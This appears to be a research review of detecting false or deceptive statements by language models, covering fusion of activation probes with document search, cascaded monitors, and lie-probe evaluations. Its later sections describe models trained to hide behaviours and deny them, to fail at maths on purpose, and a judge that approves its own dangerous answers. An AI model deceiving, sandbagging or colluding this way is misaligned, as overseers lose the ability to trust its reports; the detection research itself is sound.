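Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gained more from a simple weighted average of a probe and LettuceDetect, a language model trained to mark parts of an answer that the documents don't support. Their probe is a logistic regression on middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. Both detectors were trained on RAGTruth's training answers and tested on 2,700 others.

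| Detector | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.864 | 0.101 |
| Probe | 0.894 | 0.073 |
| Weighted average | 0.924 | 0.037 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. It fell because the two detectors' scores tend to be wrong in different directions.

Rathmayr and colleagues tried 21 weights for LettuceDetect on the test answers themselves and chose 0.45. Ranking was almost as good with equal weights (AUROC 0.9236, against 0.9240 with the chosen weight). The choice made more difference to verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, where the F1 score was 0.820 with the chosen weight and 0.804 with equal weights.

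The probe did better on summaries, scoring 0.838 to LettuceDetect's 0.746, but LettuceDetect was slightly ahead on texts written from database records, by 0.897 to 0.880. LettuceDetect works from the wording, which helps more when an answer should repeat the contents of a record than when it paraphrases its source, as a summary does.

The probe uses activations from an observer model, Qwen2.5-14B, as that model processes the documents, the question and the finished answer. Six other models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama-2, wrote the answers. Both detectors therefore measure how well an answer fits its documents, not what the model that wrote the answer represented as true, so this result doesn't show that a model's internal state adds to outside evidence about its own claims.

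The observer's activations were still far more useful than its written verdicts. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89, while asking the observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. The researchers tried only one prompt for the direct question, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Calibration depended on the share of hallucinated answers, as expected from Bayes' rule. Hallucinations made up 35% of answers overall but only about 10% of those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On these two models' answers, the combined detector still had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86, but its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 fell below 0.58.

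### Why stacking internal signals often adds little

Several studies from 2026 combined internal signals with one another and gained much less. A simple model helps explain the difference. Suppose two scores follow bell curves with the same spread for true and false claims. Let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between the average scores of false and true claims, measured in standard deviations. A score with gap d has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both scores are on the same scale, the gap for their average is

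d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the scores among claims with the same truth value. The table gives the AUROC of the average.

| AUROCs of the two scores | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Averaging works well when both scores are good and their errors differ. A weak second score makes the average worse than the better score alone, even if the two are independent. For independent scores with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.60, the best weighting gives the stronger score about three times the weight of the weaker one. Even then, the combined AUROC is only 0.81. In this model, the gain that Rathmayr and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between two strong scores.

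Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) worked under much less favourable conditions in *PARALLAX*. They used stacking, which here meant training a classifier on the outputs of four detectors that all read activations from the same layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The classifier's AUROC was lower than the best single detector's, at 0.70 against 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 0.51 against 0.57 on RAGTruth.

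They report a gain from 0.915 to 0.956 on a third dataset, HaluBench. But the comparison leaves out one of the four detectors, which scored 0.966 there without stacking. The RAGTruth scores may be low partly because the probes were trained on only about 400 answers. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 on the same benchmark.

The study also gives a reason to distrust large gains from fusion. On the medical dataset MedHallu, stacking appeared to raise the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.98. But the prompts in that test contained the reference answer, which one of the four detectors used to score 1.00, so the gain came from a flaw in the test rather than better hallucination detection.

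Other results fit the same explanation. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) combined activations, word probabilities, attention and changes between layers. The weaker signals were right on a third to a half of the cases that the activation signal got wrong, yet the combination added only 0.016 to 0.021 AUROC on unfamiliar single-fact questions. The best combination used three of the four signals. Like the coin flip in the discussion of UniFact, a weak signal will often be right where a strong one is wrong, but the combined detector needs a way to identify those cases.

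*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) found that adding a new uncertainty score to three existing ones improved them by 0.001 to 0.023 on maths problems. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that adding activations from more layers didn't reliably help a probe, but adding word probabilities did. Combining different types of internal signal can therefore help, though usually only a little.

Adding a probe to outside judges doesn't always improve results. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) added probes to a committee of judges that looked for errors in descriptions of images. Overall results didn't improve, which the paper attributes to highly correlated errors. Combining judges with each other can also fail to help. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), no combination of judges beat the best single judge.

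### Choosing weights with few labelled examples

The main ways of setting weights differ in how many labelled claims they need and in how they perform when the data change. Labelled claims are expensive, and a developer may have none from the setting where the detector will run.

| Weights | Labels needed to set them | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | Stable, but a source that stops working lowers the result |
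| Set by hand | None | Only as good as the designer's assumptions |
| Trained stacking | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Can fail if the relation between signals and errors changes |
| Fitted likelihood ratios | Some, with as few as 10 to 15 to adapt to a new setting | Held up better than logistic regression in one study |
| Based on amount of evidence | None | Adapts when a source is silent, but can give poor probabilities |

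#### Hand-set weights

Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, built a fact-checker that writes 16 candidate verdicts for each claim and scores them with a formula whose weights they chose themselves:

V = 0.6E + 0.2C − 0.3 max(0, X − E) + 0.1A + 0.1G − 0.1(1 − M).

E is the strongest support that an entailment model finds in any passage, C is the average support from the six best passages, and X is the strongest contradiction. A measures whether the candidate's verdict agrees with the entailment model, G measures whether the candidate cites the most supportive passages, and M measures how closely the claim's wording matches a passage.

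The formula scores correct verdicts of "false" too low. If E and C are 0.9, X is 0 and the other terms are perfect, a correct verdict of "true" scores 0.92. If a passage clearly refutes the claim, so that X is 0.9 and E and C are 0.05, a correct verdict of "false" scores about −0.02. The published rules replace any verdict that scores below 0.55 with "uncertain", so the system would never label a clearly refuted claim "false". Its 85% accuracy on FEVER suggests that the actual software handles refutations differently.

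Dixit and Pandey trained a logistic regression on 10,000 labelled examples to compute a confidence from several features, including V and the checking model's word probabilities, instead of using V itself as a probability. On FEVER, this roughly halved the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, from 0.161 to 0.083. The base model alone scored 0.095, so without the regression, the hand-weighted pipeline was less well calibrated than the base model.

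Training the confidence score didn't solve the problem of bad evidence. Among 250 errors the researchers examined, the system was most overconfident when the search had failed, often because it found a page about the wrong person or thing. The verdict then agreed with the passages, and none of the features showed that the passages were about the wrong subject.

#### Trained stacking

With enough suitable labels, training usually finds better weights than a person would choose. Kaman's trained classifier beat Z-FMN on both links and concepts and was far better calibrated, but its training labels came from the same dataset as the test.

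In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested how well hallucination detectors work outside their training data. They combined 18 signals, mostly from the activations and attention of a small model that reads the documents and the answer. One signal is a score from a separate model that checks whether the documents support the answer. They trained a stacked ensemble for each of seven reading models, using 72,135 labelled examples. Versions specialised for RAGTruth reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on that dataset.

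The general stacks, which add activations to a document score, had balanced accuracies of 67% to 70% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection kept out of their training. MiniCheck, which only compares the answer with the documents, did better, at 75%.

The researchers found that six to nine signals reversed direction on the new data, so values that had indicated a hallucination now indicated a correct answer. They attribute this to document length, since the training documents stopped at 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. For example, a longer document shares a smaller proportion of its words with an answer, whether or not the answer is faithful. The separate document score was among the signals that stayed stable, but the trained weights still relied on the unstable ones.

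Combining signals can also make results less consistent when the training set is small. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) trained a combination of two types of signal on about 150 questions for each category. On audio questions, where one type had scored below chance, the combination raised the AUROC by 0.18, to 0.64. But the results varied more between runs, and calibration got slightly worse in every category.

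#### Fitted likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule can require fewer labels than logistic regression because it lets researchers estimate each source's contribution separately, whereas logistic regression has to fit all the weights together. For a check that passes or fails, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues estimate how often it passes when the agent succeeds and when the agent fails. For a continuous score, they fit one bell curve to the successes and another to the failures, then take the ratio of the two curves' heights at the observed score.

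Across 15 test environments, this kind of fusion largely kept its ranking ability when the agent, its software or the dataset changed within the same type of task, while logistic regression lost much more. Unlabelled examples weren't enough when the change was larger, between household tasks in a simulated home and software engineering. With about 10 to 15 labelled examples, the method did better than the raw uncertainty scores.

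This is encouraging for claim-checking, but the study measured whether agents completed tasks, and its internal signals came mainly from word probabilities and the models' stated confidence. It didn't combine an activation probe with a document search. Using separate estimates also doesn't prevent the same evidence from being counted twice. One version of the method learned to scale down the evidence from earlier steps, and performance fell when the researchers removed this correction.

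If a developer estimates separate ratios for different kinds of claim, each estimate rests on fewer labelled claims. In the invented example at the start, 100 labelled true claims would include about five wrong refutations. Chance could easily make that three or seven, which would change the estimated ratio for a refutation from 10 to about 17 or 7. With so few examples, it may be safer to use one search ratio for similar kinds of claim. If there is no evidence that the probe detects a particular kind of error, the absence of a flag should have a ratio of 1, so that it can't weaken a refutation.

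## Using one signal to decide when to consult another

Weighing an internal score against search results requires both for every claim, and a search costs far more than an internal score. Routing saves money by scoring every claim and searching only when the score leaves doubt. But if a false claim passes the internal check, the system won't run a search that might catch the error.

### Routing by certainty and consistency

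*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) presents PCC, a fact-checker that uses two scores to decide whether and how to search.

For the first score, certainty, the checking model reads the claim and answers "True" or "False". If p_T is the total probability of tokens that mean "true" and p_F the total for "false", then

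certainty = |p_T − p_F|.

If the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.4. But if those two tokens have the same meaning, such as "True" and "true", the score is 1. This can exaggerate the model's certainty. For example, if "True" and "true" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, and "False" and "false" have 0.21 each, the score is 1 even though the total probabilities of the two answers differ by only 0.16.

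The score that Wang and colleagues call "internal certainty" comes from the output probabilities of the model that checks the claim, not from an activation probe on the target model that wrote it. It therefore can't show whether the target model believed the claim.

For the second score, consistency, the checking model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. An entailment model estimates how likely each pair of explanations is to be contradictory, and

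consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction.

For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer will name Canberra under both assumptions, so its consistency might be 0.9. A model that hasn't learned it may produce explanations that name Sydney under one assumption and Melbourne under the other, which might give 0.2. With five explanations on each side, the score requires generating ten explanations and making 50 comparisons, so it also takes a fair amount of compute.

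The two scores sort claims into four groups, with thresholds that the researchers chose from the distributions of the scores.

| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | PCC answers without searching | PCC searches for evidence on the point where the explanations contradict each other most |
| **Low certainty** | The model identifies what information is missing, and PCC searches for it | A search agent runs repeated searches and reviews the evidence before giving a verdict |

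#### Accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared PCC with three systems that always search and with FIRE (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024). In FIRE, the checking model either gives a verdict or writes a search query, depending on how confident it is. The table shows F1 scores with GPT-4o as the checking model.

| Claims | Best system that always searches | FIRE | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (science), true | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
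| SciFact, false | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELM-WK (written by language models), true | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| FELM-WK, false | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVER (facts from several articles), true | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| HoVER, false | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

PCC leads in every row. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it beat the best always-searching system in four rows, tied in one and lost in one. The SciFact and HoVER tests had only 187 and 190 claims, so gaps of 0.03 or 0.04 there could be due to chance. On FELM-WK, the older systems' scores are identical to those Xie and colleagues published in 2024. Wang and colleagues probably reused them, in which case changes in the models or in Google's results could explain part of PCC's lead.

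A fairer comparison kept FIRE's search and changed only the signal that triggers it. PCC's scores led to better verdicts than the model's stated confidence on all three datasets. PCC may not need both scores, since consistency alone was better calibrated than the combined score in 9 of 15 model-dataset pairs.

The researchers also compare PCC's focused queries with a general search agent on the two mixed groups. The focused queries do better in five of six comparisons in the paper's table, but according to the text, the agent did better in two of those five. The researchers don't report the error rate for claims that PCC judged without searching, which would show how safe it is to skip the search.

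#### Search cost

Wang and colleagues also don't report how many searches PCC made, so we don't know how many it saves. Xie and colleagues do report costs for FIRE and for SAFE, one of the systems that always search. The table covers 559 claims from three datasets.

| System and checking model | Search cost | Model cost | False claims caught: FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
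| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $2.93 | $0.43 | 79% | 44% | 69% |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.20 | $0.14 | 59% | 44% | 67% |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $2.93 | $6.34 | 77% | 60% | 60% |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | $0.60 | $3.35 | 71% | 54% | 67% |

Each search cost about a tenth of a cent. SAFE searched five times per claim, while FIRE with GPT-4o-mini searched about once for every three claims. It also accepted more of the true claims than SAFE on all three datasets, but on FacTool-QA it missed 41% of the false claims, about twice as many as SAFE.

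Requiring FIRE to search at least once didn't clearly help. On a fourth dataset, the requirement nearly doubled the search cost. FIRE caught 78% of false claims there, up from 74%, but it also rejected 19% of true claims, up from 16%.

Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to write out its reasoning, it searched far more often, and the search cost rose from $0.20 to $0.59. The controllers that Pavlíček and colleagues tested always searched at least once, so they could never cost less than a single search. FIRE and PCC save money because they can skip the first search.

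### Searching only when a document leaves doubt

The scientific fact-checker in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* starts with a claim and one document, such as a research abstract. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words. For each fact, the system finds the most relevant passage, and a smaller model, MiniCheck-7B, estimates the probability that the passage supports the fact.

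A fact that scores 0.80 or more counts as supported, and one that scores 0.25 or less counts as refuted. Only scores in between trigger a web search of approved sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization. MiniCheck then scores the fact again with the new evidence, and another model combines the results into a verdict on the whole claim.

On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 score of 66.7%, compared with 62.0% without search and 60.3% without dividing claims into facts. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search scored 65.8%, so the advantage over a simpler design is small. The paper reports that "only a minority" of facts needed a search but gives no exact share or cost.

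If the web evidence contradicts the supplied document, the system answers "not enough information". This keeps it from replacing a good document with a bad web page or accepting an outdated document, but it also means the system gives no verdict when one source is clearly better. The system can detect these contradictions only if it searches. If an outdated document clearly supports a claim, the score will be above 0.80 and the system will not search.

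The lower threshold carries a different risk. MiniCheck measures support, so it can give a low score to a claim the document never mentions, as well as to one it contradicts. The system may therefore label a true but unmentioned claim "refuted" without searching for it.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a cascade that avoids this second risk. The cascade accepts a small model's verdict only if the verdict is "supported" and the model's confidence is above 0.99. It sends every other claim to a larger language model.

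### Probes as a first filter

None of these fact-checkers uses activations to decide when to search, but the survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists three question-answering systems that use a model's internal states this way. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) describes a predictor that uses internal states to estimate, before the model writes anything, how much retrieved text would improve an answer. A probe may not be the best trigger, though. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that output confidence detected errors about as well as probes, or better, in all the tested models above 410 million parameters, and recommends using both.

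The best evidence for putting a probe first comes from safety monitoring. The two systems below detect risky or harmful requests, not false claims.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes' average AUROC across six test sets was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors. The probes needed about a millionth of the monitors' computation because Llama had already produced the activations while answering the user.

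When 1% of ordinary conversations were wrongly flagged, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter. Their cascade ranks conversations by probe score, sends those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averages the two scores for the conversations it sends. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, sending 40% of conversations was as accurate as running that model on all of them.

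Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the probe had the most trouble in the middle of the ranking. If only 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, the middle 40% would consist almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so a developer would have to choose a different range.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The probe alone clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model classifies the requests in between.

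Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade of the two, which sent about 8% of requests to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone. They put its cost at about a fiftieth of Flash's. Because some requests ran to a million tokens, 8% of the requests can account for much less than 8% of the cost.

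Sending more requests to the language model eventually raised the error, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than the model on requests with extreme scores. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, though the large cost difference is clear. The work informed Google's use of probes in Gemini.

These results show that a filter that uses little compute can preserve most of the accuracy of a model that uses more, but they don't establish that a truth probe would filter as well. The wording of a request for help with an attack often gives evidence of its purpose, while a false claim, such as a wrong birth date, can look exactly like a true one.

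### How many false claims a cascade misses

Suppose the first stage sends 90% of false claims to the second, and the second catches 85% of those it receives. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, 100 never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage would catch only 90%. This one misses another 135.

This assumes that every false claim has the same chance of reaching the second stage. Suppose instead that some false claims are confident errors, which the first stage never passes on, and that it still passes on 90% of the other false claims.

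| Share of false claims that are confident errors | Caught by the cascade | Caught if the second stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 61.2% | 72% |
| 40% | 45.9% | 54% |

In every row, the second stage still catches 85% of the false claims it receives, so its results alone do not show the loss.

"Never" is an extreme assumption, since Cheang and colleagues' probe flagged some of the errors caused by false associations. PCC doesn't use a probe, but it can also let confident errors through. If the checking model has learned a false fact, it may give a confident verdict and repeat that fact under both assumptions. The claim then scores high on certainty and consistency, and PCC accepts it without a search. Xie and colleagues traced 16 of FIRE's 135 errors to false facts in the checking model's memory.

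The second stage may also be most accurate on the confident errors that the first stage never sends to it, because these errors often concern well-known subjects with plenty of documents. Suppose 20% of false claims are confident errors, and a search would catch 95% of these and 75% of the rest. Searching for every claim would catch 79% of all false claims, while the cascade would catch 54%.

### Routing compared with fusion

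The savings have to be weighed against the false claims that are missed. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims are false, in the earlier case without confident errors. The first stage sends 90% of the false claims to the search, along with 20% of the true ones by mistake. The search rejects 85% of the false claims it checks and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones.

| Method | Claims searched | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
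|---|---|---|---|
| Search for every claim | 10,000 | 850 | 450 |
| Route doubtful claims to search | 2,700 | 765 | 90 |

Routing cuts the number of searches by 73% and wrongly rejects far fewer true claims, but misses 85 more false ones.

A fusion system searches for evidence on all 10,000 claims and uses the first stage's score to interpret each result. When both stages count against a claim, it has an 89% chance of being false (765 out of 855). When the first stage accepts a claim but the search finds evidence against it, the chance is 19% (85 out of 445). A fusion system can send these 445 claims to a person, whereas a routing system accepts them all without finding that evidence.

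Finding the 85 extra false claims takes 7,300 more searches. These cost about $48 at Han and colleagues' estimate of $6.60 per thousand claims, and reviewing the 445 claims takes additional time. The extra expense and time are small for a medical reference work but may not be for a chatbot that produces millions of claims a day.

A system can also combine the methods. For the conversations they sent on to the language model, McKenzie and colleagues averaged its score with the probe's, which gave more consistent results than using the language model's score alone. Averaging can't help with cases that the first stage doesn't send on.

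### Checking a sample of the accepted claims

A developer can estimate how many false claims the first stage accepts by checking a random sample of the accepted claims. In the example, the first stage accepts 7,300 claims, of which 100 are false, so a sample of 500 would contain about 7 false ones. If 20% of the false claims were confident errors, the first stage would accept 280 false claims, and the sample would contain about 19 of them.

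Search alone can't measure this difference well. In the first sample, it would label about 6 of the 7 false claims as refuted, but also about 25 true ones. In the second, it would label about 16 false claims and 24 true ones as refuted. People therefore need to review the refuted claims and some of the others, since search also misses some false claims.

The estimate is rough when errors are rare. If 7 of 500 sampled claims are false, the 7,300 could plausibly include anywhere from about 40 to 210 false claims. Even if a sample of 300 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

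The sample can also show which kinds of error the first signal misses. If most of the errors involve famous people, the developer can search for evidence on every claim about famous people, whatever its first score. Checking only claims that fell just short of the threshold would take fewer searches, but it would miss the confident errors, whose scores are far from the threshold.

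## Do lie probes read what a model believes?

Searching for evidence on every claim catches more falsehoods, but it doesn't distinguish lies from honest errors. Some lies are about the model itself, so there is no document to check them against. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained a model to assume that its user is a woman and to deny making that assumption. When a user asked about this, the model replied that it had no information about their gender, which an ordinary chatbot could say truthfully.

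To tell these two replies apart, a checker needs evidence about what the model believes. A probe helps only if it provides that evidence, rather than just indicating that the claim is false or that the model is playing a role.

### The argument for internal methods

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an essay by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a model's output may contain no trace of a lie. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal unless given a password. A judge that questioned the model got only convincing denials.

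The essay accepts that a model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex. But a model that lies only when it won't be caught, or that invents plausible excuses, probably needs an internal representation of the truth it is hiding, and a probe could detect that representation.

The team also doubts that judges will always be trustworthy. It trained one that assessed the safety of answers accurately, except that it approved dangerous answers it had written itself. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude in this way. The essay concedes that a probe may pick up the wrong feature, and that judges may handle new situations better because they draw on broad knowledge.

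Early results were encouraging. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced what later studies call the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research. Its main version learns from true statements that Llama-3.3-70B processes twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to be deceptive. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe has to tell the two instructions apart before the statement is complete. In tests of deception, such as concealing insider trading, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The researchers reported that it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat.

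Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded across all the responses, so the share of responses flagged could differ from 1%. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in a role-playing test, down from 96%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs. Even the correct threshold sets the false positive rate at 1% only for unrelated chat, and the rate may be different for honest answers to questions that tempt a model to lie.

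### Establishing what a model believes

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples where they know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack good ones. They compare some models to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be following a similar habit. A model told to play a liar may only be acting, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes instead of making it lie.

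Cooney and colleagues add that the task is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases in which some method can already detect the lie.

One study examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to assume a female user, assumed a male user in 23% of tests. Llama-3.3-70B, the basis for many of these models, is also unreliable when describing itself. Without any such training, it confessed to four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about them.

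For their own tests, the researchers count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false at the time, whatever the model's intent. They used two sets of lies.

The prompted lies come from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that used pressure, role-play or direct instruction to encourage lying. The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This shows that the model had the right answer available, but not that it still believed that answer while playing a role.

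The trained lies come from 13 models based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each model has one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing at maths in English. To train each model, the researchers described its behaviour in a system prompt, collected the base model's reasoning and replies, had another model lightly edit them, and trained the base model on the edited text without the prompt. The trained models discuss the behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies.

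The researchers kept only denials where the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models to write such reasoning, they also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, the model that assumes a female user translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form "allée". The older Qwen models with a gender belief acted on it in 60% of such tests, and the newer ones in 78%. The models that fail at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence than earlier studies had, though it doesn't prove that the belief was active during each denial.

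### Prompted lies and trained lies

The study compares four detectors. The Apollo probe averages its score over the reply. The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. A third detector uses the log-probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which receives the model's reasoning and reply but not its system prompt.

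The table gives medians, except for the judge's result on prompted lies, which is the range for the two Qwen base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
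| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time. But its threshold came from ordinary chat, and few lies scored above it. If the probe flagged no honest answers, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only 4% of lies.

The size of each drop is less certain than the table suggests. The paper says the prompted-lie results come from the same base models, but in its per-model table, DYL scores 0.88 and 0.93 on those two models and the unrelated questions score 0.76 and 0.80. Based on those figures, the drop is larger for DYL than the medians suggest and smaller for the unrelated questions.

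The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender denials with a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without training. DYL scored 0.85 on the prompted denials, which suggests that training weakened its signal.

The judge's lead comes partly from how the researchers verified belief. They kept a lie only if the model's reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. This filter removed lies that left no trace in the reasoning, which would have been harder for the judge, so the comparison can't show how well a judge would detect them.

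On prompted lies from Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60, while the Apollo probe scored 0.74 to 0.84. GPT-5.5 Pro could probably tell that many of the trivia answers were wrong, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lied or made a mistake.

Across the 31 models, all four detectors did better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). But on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable, the best result from activations or log-probabilities was 0.91. The researchers consider this too low for confident claims about a model's beliefs, though a weaker signal could help an audit when combined with other evidence.

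### Falsehoods told in character

A model playing a role can state a falsehood without disbelieving it. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist may write that the Moon landing was faked, although it says otherwise as an ordinary assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts such a statement as a lie because it contradicts the model's "default belief", the answer the model gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie.

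The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. In the simplest test, the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by recognising the system prompt. In a harder version, they placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

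They also built three tests in which another property points the wrong way:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model considers the false answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt gives a character a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to state it.
- **Compliance:** the model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]", so the correct answer breaks the instruction.

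The table shows AUROCs for five of the ten probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to give true answers higher lie scores than it gives actual lies.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, trained on instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| DYL | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
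| Trained on true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Eight of the nine older probes scored below 0.4 on compliance. The ninth scored 0.96, but its ranking was reversed in other tests. Many lie probes may therefore partly measure whether a reply follows instructions. When a model is told to play a flat-earther, such a probe can rate the true answer as more suspicious than the false one.

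The new probe was trained on true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising because its training was designed to remove those confusions. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is more impressive. But the list of confusions is probably incomplete, because DYL was nearly perfect on all three special tests for Gemma 4 and still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

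These results also don't establish that the new probe tracks belief rather than truth. The researchers discarded every question the assistant answered wrongly, so the test contains no honest errors, where belief and truth would differ.

Whether the statements are lies depends on the definition of lying. If playing a conspiracy theorist temporarily changes what the model believes, the claim about the Moon landing is a lie under von Klinski's definition but not under Cooney's. A developer who wants to protect users from falsehoods might want a warning in both cases, while one investigating whether a model is deceptive might not.

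### Different probes for different kinds of deception

If a probe mostly learns the contrast between its training prompts, the wording of those prompts should strongly affect its performance. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts.

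They then wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and lying under pressure. Over ten datasets, the original Apollo prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.69. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.72. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset gave 0.80, but they chose these probes after seeing the results. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies about known facts, where prompts about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.37 to 0.70.

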